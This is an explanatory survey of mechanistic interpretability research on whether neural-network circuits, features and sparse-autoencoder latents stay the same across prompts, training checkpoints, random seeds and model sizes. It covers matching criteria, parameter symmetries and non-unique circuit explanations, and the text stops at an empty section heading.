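# Whether circuits and features in neural networks keep their identity across inputs, training and model size

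## What counts as the same component

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. When they find a component that does something recognisable, they give it a name, such as "name mover head" or "curve detector". Naming a component makes it easy to assume that it also works on other inputs, was already present earlier in training, and has a counterpart in a larger model of the same family. Whether this is true is an empirical question, but answering it requires a criterion for when two components count as the same.

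Some theories of how trained networks acquire values depend heavily on the assumption that a component remains the same component as training changes it. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes an agent trained by reinforcement as a bundle of "shards", subcircuits that steer behaviour in certain kinds of situations, and models the larger ones as players in a negotiation game. In one example, a person turns down a prestigious law school for fear of feeding an egoistic streak. On this account, the person's other shards are preventing the egoistic one from growing, which makes sense only if the shard that would grow later is the same one they oppose now. Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, likewise treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain and reach agreements, which later versions of the agent may be under heavy pressure to break. Ngo assumes that these subagents have some awareness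 of their own situation, but concedes that this is less plausible for lower-level subagents.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outputs, merge the distributions by a weighted product, and work out when every subagent gains from the merger. Their formal analysis covers a single time step, so it doesn't need a way to identify the same subagent at different times. A model of repeated bargaining would need one, because each party responds to what the others did in earlier rounds.

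### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. If h is the stream on its way into a layer, the layer computes, leaving out some rescaling,

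h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one part contributed to it.

The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which move information between positions. One pair of a head's weight matrices determines which earlier positions it reads from, and a second pair determines what it takes from them and writes into the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to map the result back to the stream. The coordinates between the two matrices are the neurons.

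Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are components, so each has a fixed address in the architecture. Head 9.6, for instance, is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

A component's address gives its location, but the component may respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They proposed that the feature is a better unit than the neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a particular combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction.

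Nobody hands the researcher a list of these directions. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard form, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D, with offsets b and c, do the work:

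z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none negative. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between h and its reconstruction ĥ, and many variants add a penalty that keeps z sparse. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 entries in z for one layer of GPT-2 and allowed 64 of them to be active on any one token.

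Each entry of z is a latent. Its row of E controls when it fires, and its column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents features, but a latent is only a candidate feature, because the SAE will produce a full dictionary whether or not its latents correspond to distinct parts of the network's computation.

### Circuits, and how researchers test them

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges carry information between them. The standard example for components comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the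 task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 audit of GPT-2 small, still uses the task, partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the names, places and sentence templates vary in a controlled way.

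Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main line of the computation has three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and signal that this name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads, at the last position, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

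Unlike name movers, negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Previous token heads and induction heads give the model a second way to detect that "John" is repeated. The seventh class, the backup name movers, normally contributes little but takes over the copying when a researcher disables the regular name movers.

An induction head completes repeated patterns. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". A previous token head in an earlier layer has already written, at the position of "Sally", that the word before it was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Sally" and copies it as the prediction. An induction head in the IOI circuit attends in the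 same way, to the token after the first "John", but Wang and colleagues found that its output there serves as a pointer and a sign of duplication. The same kind of head can therefore have two roles, where a role is the job a component does in a given circuit.

Researchers support claims of this kind by intervening on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution and record what happens to the output. Setting the contribution to zero is crude because later layers may rely on its average value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They instead used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar and erases the information about which name is repeated. In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input and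 overwrite a component's activation with its value from another input. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the overwriting to chosen routes out of the component to separate its direct effect on the output from effects that pass through other heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in this way sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it.

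They then tested what the first three heads do when attending to a name. In over 95% of trials, the name was among the five tokens whose scores the head's output raised most, compared with under 20% for an average head. The label "name mover" summarises a causal effect and a copying test, both measured on one model after training.

### Other copies to compare with

To study persistence, a researcher needs more than one network. These can be checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, or models from separate runs with different seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. SAEs have seeds too, so two SAEs can differ even when they are trained on activations from the same layer of the same frozen model.

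Much of the research on checkpoints uses the Pythia models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues introduced in *Pythia* (2023). They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and then trained all eight sizes again on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, taken at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) from step 1,000 onwards. Researchers can therefore date a change in the first few hundred steps to within a doubling of training time, but a later change only to within 1,000 steps. A 14-million-parameter model was added to the suite later, and *Start Making Sense(s)*, a 2025 study of attention heads, used all 154 of its checkpoints.

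All the models saw the training data in the same order, so data order cannot explain differences between sizes, but the models differ in more than parameter count. The 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers with 8 heads each, and the 12-billion model has 36 layers with 40 heads each. The total number of heads does not always rise with model size. The 1-billion model has 128, a third as many as the 410-million model. Biderman and colleagues also used lower learning rates for larger models.

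Olah and colleagues stated the universality hypothesis in 2020 as the third of three speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a few simple visual features appeared in several image classifiers with different architectures. These features included detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture.

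Barez and colleagues separate a weak version of the universality hypothesis, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They judge the weak version better supported. Sawant and Krejčí write that without universality, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because every network might have its own procedure for every task. Olah and colleagues were less pessimistic, and thought that if the hypothesis proved false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope those stopped changing every year. That approach would still require components to persist within one model, which universality does not address.

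### Four criteria of sameness

The simplest criterion is the component's address. Head 9.6 at step 100,000 and head 9.6 at step 101,000 are the same head by definition, even if they behave differently, so researchers can use the address to track how a head's role changes during training. This criterion does not extend far beyond one training run. Most of the 1,440 heads in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model have addresses that do not exist in the 70-million-parameter model, which has only 48 heads. Latent 512 in one SAE also has no special connection with latent 512 in another, because the order of the dictionary is arbitrary.

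Most researchers compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Gerasimov and colleagues, following earlier work, count two latents as a match when their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That is far above chance in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but it still allows matched directions to be up to 46 degrees apart. Cosine similarity also requires both vectors to have the same number of coordinates, so it cannot directly compare latents from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, with latents from the 12-billion-parameter model, whose residual stream has 5,120.

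Units can also be compared by their firing patterns, even between networks of different sizes or designs. Researchers feed the same inputs to both networks, record how strongly each unit responds to each input, and compute the correlation between the responses of a unit in one network and a unit in the other. But units that detect different things can correlate strongly if those things often occur together. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, which would correlate strongly despite being importantly different features. How well the correlation distinguishes them depends on whether the sample includes enough images of fur without dogs, such as cats and fur coats.

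*Beyond SAEs*, a 2026 paper on image models, paired latents across seeds once by decoder direction and once by their mean activation on each of 50,000 images. Both pairings ranked the competing training methods in the same order. Because the rankings are based on averages, they don't show whether the two pairings gave any particular latent the same partner.

The fourth criterion is causal role: two parts are the same if intervening on them has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied it to SAEs on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired the latents of two SAEs with different seeds one to one, so that the partners' directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated a latent, separately ablated its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the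 error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images, and a pair passes when ε is at most 0.25. Across three settings, with 2,560 pairs in each, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the passes are not an accident of a lenient test.

Li also gives a formula that shows how the criteria fit together. Take the same error at the layer where the SAE sits, before the rest of the network has run. It equals

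1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the similarity of the two firing patterns (also a cosine), and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose that c is 0.7, just enough for a match by the usual threshold, and that the two latents fire in perfect proportion, so that ρ is 1. Even with the most favourable r the error is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, twice Li's tolerance. To get down to 0.25, the product of c and ρ must reach about 0.87. Two latents can point in exactly the same direction and still fail if they fire on different parts of the image.

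Directions predict well whether two latents can stand in for one another if the standard is strict enough. On the first set of test images, a rule requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 misclassified at most 3.4% of the pairs in any setting. A rule based on the layer formula misclassified at most 1.3%. The share of latents counted as "recurring" at a threshold of 0.7 therefore measures how many have a similar counterpart, and will usually be larger than the share that could stand in for one another.

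Within a single model, an attention head's causal role can move to a head at a different address. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, heads at other addresses took over the copying. The circuit therefore kept its name movers if we identify them by role, but lost them without replacement if we identify them by address.

### From similarities to pairs

The usual way to compare two sets, such as the heads in two circuits or the inputs on which two latents fire, is Jaccard overlap (intersection over union), which is the number of members the sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Two circuits of 26 heads with 20 in common have 32 distinct heads between them, so their overlap is 20/32, or 0.63. This figure needs to be compared with a baseline, such as two random choices of 26 heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small, which would share about five heads and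 overlap by about 0.1. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) used Jaccard overlap to pair up latents from SAEs on two different models of gene activity.

Turning a table of similarities into pairs requires a matching rule, and two are common. Best match pairs each old latent with the most similar new latent, so several old latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching allows each new latent at most one partner and picks the assignment with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian method finds efficiently.

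Suppose that an early dictionary contains latents A and B, a later one contains X and Y, and the cosines are these:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Best match assigns both A and B to X, so the two latents appear to have merged and Y appears to be new. One-to-one matching uses the assignment with the highest total cosine. Pairing A with X and B with Y gives 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20, while pairing A with Y and B with X gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. The method therefore matches A with Y, even though A is closer to X, and both A and B now seem to have survived, each with a cosine above 0.7.

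The same four cosines also allow a third reading. Running best match backwards, from the new dictionary to the old, matches both X and Y to A. A then seems to have split in two, as latents do when a dictionary grows (feature splitting), and B seems to have disappeared.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the two rules on SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Most latents with a consistent partner under one-to-one matching were about as well aligned as under best match. Where best match found a closer partner, that partner was already matched to another latent, as with A above. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of matched latents under the two rules had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978. The choice of rule therefore hardly affects estimates of what fraction of a dictionary recurs, but it can matter a great deal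 when tracing a particular latent. In the example, A and B count as matched under both rules, so the overlap is perfect, but the rules pair them differently.

One-to-one matching between dictionaries of equal size gives every latent a partner, however poor, so the pairing means little without a similarity threshold. If one dictionary is larger, some of its latents must go unmatched, even if they are near-copies of latents that were matched. Best match also needs a threshold. It pairs every old latent with its closest new one, whatever the dictionary sizes, but it reports a merger whenever two old latents have the same closest match. Confirming that old latents A and B really merged into a new latent X requires the other criteria, such as whether X fires wherever A or B used to fire and whether ablating X has the same effect as ablating both A and B did.

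## Why a trained network has no unique list of parts

Every criterion of sameness requires a list of parts to compare. Such a list is hard to establish because networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function, and a single set of weights can contain several circuits that all pass the usual tests.

### Relabelling the neurons

An MLP block's output is a sum with one term per neuron. Let neuron j read the input x through weights wⱼ, with offset bⱼ, and write along the vector aⱼ. A block of m neurons then computes

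Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), for j = 1 to m

apart from a constant. If neurons 1 and 2 trade all their weights, the first two terms change places and the sum stays the same for every input. Any other reordering works too, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows in the same way. There are m candidates for first place, m − 1 for second place and so on, which makes m! orderings: 6 for three neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. Each MLP block of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. The heads of an attention layer also add their outputs together, so they can trade addresses within their layer.

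This permutation symmetry holds for any activation function σ. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) contrasts it with a scaling symmetry that only some functions allow. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone, so doubling wⱼ and bⱼ while halving aⱼ doubles the neuron's activation without changing the output.

We therefore can't use addresses to match parts between two networks that started from different random weights. Head 9.6 copies names in GPT-2 small, but if OpenAI had trained the model again with another seed, head 9.5 would have been just as likely to do so.

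### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream has a continuous symmetry. Take an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Now build a copy of the network whose stream holds Qh wherever the original holds h. An MLP block reads the stream through a matrix W and writes to it through a matrix V. In the copy, replace W with WQᵀ and V with QV. The block then receives

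WQᵀQh = Wh

exactly as before, and the updated stream is

Qh + QVσ(Wh) = Q(h + Vσ(Wh))

which is the original result, rotated. Attention heads also read and write through matrices, so the same replacement works for them. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one Q. The copy then gives the same output as the original on every text.

A feature with direction d in the original network has direction Qd in the copy. For a random Q in hundreds of dimensions, the cosine between d and Qd is close to zero, so a researcher who matched features by direction would conclude that the networks had almost nothing in common. Matching by firing pattern or causal role would pair every feature correctly.

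Whether the symmetry is exact depends on how the transformer normalizes the residual stream before each block. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotations preserve length, so the symmetry is exact, and *SliceGPT* (2024) states this invariance as a theorem. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this step singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Most rotations move that direction, so the symmetry is no longer exact. This is partly a result of how LayerNorm is written, because *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites it as RMSNorm plus linear maps that neighbouring weight matrices can absorb.

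RMSNorm and LayerNorm usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved which changes of coordinates leave the model's output the same if the gains stay in the normalization layers. RMSNorm models with distinct gains allow any reordering of the coordinates and any choice of sign flips, while LayerNorm models allow reorderings and a single flip of all signs at once. Full rotations are possible again once the gains are folded into the adjacent weights.

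Training can favour some axes even when the network's function does not depend on the choice of axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a trained 200-million-parameter model and found a negligible change in its loss. Yet a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, whereas arbitrary axes should have left large features spread thinly over all 1,280. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the extreme values to the optimiser, Adam, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Two later experiments support this explanation. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, a 12-million-parameter model trained by plain gradient descent had no favoured axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) ran Adam in rotated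 coordinates, and the signs of favoured axes nearly vanished.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorted optimisers by whether rotated copies of a model stay equivalent during training. They do under gradient descent, momentum, Muon and Shampoo, but not under Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor, which treat each coordinate separately. Singh tested this on a related symmetry inside attention heads, whose attention pattern depends only on the product of two matrices. Two models that began as the same function diverged at Adam's first step, and by the end of training their matrix products differed by 56%. Copies that are only reordered or sign-flipped do stay equivalent under Adam. Adam therefore makes a model's axes distinct from other directions, but which axis carries which information still depends on the random start.

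### One plane, many pairs of directions

The same freedom exists inside a single network. Suppose that a model represents the size p and the danger q of an animal as a point in a plane,

h = p u + q v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives u′ = (u + v)/√2 and v′ = (v − u)/√2. The same point is then

h = p′ u′ + q′ v′, with p′ = (p + q)/√2 and q′ = (q − p)/√2

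Suppose one researcher reports features for size and danger, and another rotates those axes by 45 degrees and reports "large and dangerous" and "more dangerous than large". An animal with size 3 and danger 1 has coordinates of about 2.83 and −1.41 on the second pair. Both pairs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Rotating the axes by any other angle would also work, so infinitely many pairs describe the plane, even without counting pairs that are not perpendicular.

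The data can favour one pair over the other. If most animals in the training text are notable for size or for danger but rarely both, the first pair describes them with fewer non-zero numbers, so training an SAE for sparsity will favour it. If the points spread evenly in all directions, the two pairs are equally sparse. This is one way that SAEs could learn the same subspace but different directions within it, a pattern Gerasimov and colleagues report.

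### Listing every explanation of a small network

These symmetries concern weights and directions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the tests used in mechanistic interpretability at least identify only one circuit and one algorithm. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list and check all the candidate explanations.

One study's main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The researchers ran every possible subgraph by itself and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations.

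They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested these neurons with a form of activation patching, in which the output had to change as the formula predicted in every case.

| Is it unique? | What passed in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
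| The algorithm | Both of the formulas they tried |
| The algorithm's location | 159 locations across the two formulas |

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network, which shows how the numbers grow so large. One neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes "not both" if the cut-off between "off" and "on" is low, and "neither" if the cut-off is higher. Another neuron in the same layer can be read in the same two ways. In half of the interpretations, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half these roles are swapped.

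Other differences are slight. The first two interpretations on the list disagree only about what the output neuron would do with a combination of values that no input produces. The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations, though the swapped gates show that there is more than one. In the same network, 4 of the 56 enumerated formulas fitted, in 12 locations.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm locations from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks with no valid explanation, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm location.

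More demanding training did not reliably reduce the number of possible explanations. Networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

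A circuit for XOR has to be right on only four combinations of inputs. Language models face far more varied inputs, but they too contain alternative circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve the IOI task, with a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit already found. Two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289, chose the right name every time but had only 96 edges in common, an overlap of 4.1%. Across 20 searches, all the circuits shared 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one. Circuits found without the penalty shared 20 of 6,560. The test set all other edges to zero, so it measured what a circuit can do alone, which may differ from what it contributes in the intact model.

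In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) changed selected neurons and left the rest of the model running. For each two-step question, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first step's question. This usually moved the model's preference from the final answer (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the full group changed the preference on 28 questions. On 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it too. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer.

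Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this to the non-unique circuits it reports in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Many descriptions do not imply drift

The symmetry arguments show that a relabelled or rotated copy of a network would work equally well, but not that training turns the network into that copy. None of these results shows that a component's function changes during training. Within one training run, we can still identify a component by its position in the network, so the symmetries matter mainly when we compare separate runs.

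Sweeney matched the residual-stream coordinates of several base models with those of versions trained further, and 96.2% to 100% of the coordinates matched their old positions. For Qwen2-1.5B and a descendant of the separately pretrained Qwen2.5, the figure was 0.2%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves coordinates in place, but it does not cover early pretraining, when a network changes most.

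The results of Méloux and colleagues concern different ways to describe one fixed set of weights. If a search returns one valid circuit at step 100,000 and a different valid circuit at step 101,000, the model may therefore not have changed. To show that the model changed, a researcher has to test the first circuit again at the second checkpoint.

### Keeping what is shared, or choosing one description

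One response is to make claims only about what all the equivalent descriptions share. In the animal example, that means reporting the plane rather than a pair of directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit when they cannot single out one.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) reply to Méloux and colleagues by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task, then check whether the internal representations of one model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. On the IOI task, the resulting equivalence score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within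 the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method can compare algorithms across model sizes without matching individual heads. But using it requires knowing which components are safe to alter, and in this test that knowledge came from circuits other researchers had already found.

The other response is to add criteria until only one description is left. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, the obvious criterion, did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that simplicity also cannot decide between two equally simple explanations when a symmetry exchanges them.

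Stricter tests do more to reduce the differences between candidate circuits. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits only to pick the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.06. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34. That is still far from a single circuit, but the increase means that some of the variety came from using a weaker test.

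## Circuits extracted repeatedly from one model on different inputs

Chen and colleagues found their many IOI circuits by deliberately searching for alternatives. Researchers who run an extraction method twice on one frozen model, with different prompts, often get two different circuits without searching for them. The weights are the same both times, so the circuits differ because the model processes the two sets of prompts differently or because the method picked out different parts of one computation. Comparing the circuits' edges does not show which explanation is right.

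### How automated extraction works

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand. Automated methods start with a graph of the full model, in which an edge connects each head or MLP block to every later one that can receive its output. They then search for a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour. Most need each prompt paired with an altered version that has a different correct answer. For IOI, the altered prompt can keep the sentence and swap the roles of the two names.

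ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) finds a circuit by testing a model's edges one at a time. It replaces the activation passing along an edge with the one from the altered prompt (resample ablation), then measures how much the model's output probabilities change. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

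When either of two edges would do the job, the order of deletion determines which one stays. Deleting the first changes little because the second is still there, but deleting the second as well would do damage, so it stays. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that small differences between sets of prompts can determine which of several workable routes remains.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. If an activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, its score is

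score = (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)/m

Each g is the gradient of the log-probability of the right answer with respect to the activation, taken at one of m points on the straight line between the two inputs. The method keeps the edges or components with the largest absolute scores. With m = 5, it is fast enough that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, could extract a separate circuit from each of 1,000 prompts per task.

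### Variation that comes from the method

The EAP-IG formula treats the activation as if it changed evenly along the line from one input to the other. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weighted the gradient at each step by the activation's actual change over that step. To compare the two rules, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each rule to extract a circuit from each sample. Circuits from the new rule overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. Some of the variation between samples therefore comes from the scoring rule rather than the model.

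The settings of a method can matter even more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a test of a Llama model on the Greater-Than task, which is to complete a span of years with a later year. Changing how EAP-IG combined its scores and replaced activations produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086.

Extraction from a single prompt can also miss a circuit that exists. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that EAP-IG fails on some prompts to find a small circuit that reproduces the model's performance, even though the circuit it finds for a paraphrase works on the original prompt. In such cases, the difference between the two circuits is not evidence that the model handles the two wordings differently.

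### Heads and MLP blocks recur, neurons mostly do not

Li and Subramani asked how much of a circuit recurs from one prompt to the next within a task. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For prompt i, the circuit Cᵢ consists of the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit S_P consists of the units that appear in at least P percent of the prompts' circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

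Reuse@P = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

In Llama-3.2-3B, each prompt's circuit has 70 units (attention heads and MLP blocks). If 62 of them also appear in at least half of the other circuits, that prompt contributes 62/70, or 0.89, to the reuse score. If the method chose units at random, almost none would appear in half of the other circuits, and the score would be close to zero.

Li and Subramani also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They set the circuit's activations to zero and measured the loss in accuracy, then did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the loss from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the others. They repeated everything with a second extraction method, relevance patching (RelP), which computes the gradients by different rules.

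| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50%, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median Reuse@50%, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for one task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, a task has a fairly stable circuit, but removing it damages other tasks about as much as its own. The neurons that recur matter mostly to their own task, but they are only a small part of what each prompt uses. Mean ablation gave the same contrast.

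Component reuse is high partly because the models have few MLP blocks and the circuits include many of them. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a 10% circuit contains 24 components. On addition, almost all of the components that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so the circuits could hardly have differed. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start-of-text marker whatever the task. These components do persist across inputs, but we learn little from this about how the model adds numbers or picks a name.

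Li and Subramani found that mean reuse of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from the addition task. Recurrence was a poor guide to importance on IOI. Ablating the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top latents sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

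The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A claim that two tasks share a circuit, or that a circuit has changed, therefore means little unless the same method produced both circuits. EAP-IG was better at finding components that matter. Compared with ablating random components of the same types, ablating the EAP-IG circuits removed an additional 56% of the models' original accuracy, while ablating the RelP circuits removed only an additional 11%.

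Li and Subramani also measured reuse at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. When a component counted as reused only if it appeared in the circuits for at least 95% of prompts, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI and below 20% on every other task.

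This decline does not show that components lost their roles, because the measure compares prompts at one checkpoint, not a circuit with its earlier version. The model was also close to guessing on most of the tasks for most of the main stage, so the components that recurred early may not have been solving anything. In the clearest case, IOI, a larger circuit made from the top 30% of components was important to the task from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but much less important after a final stage of training on curated data.

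### Different circuits that do the same job

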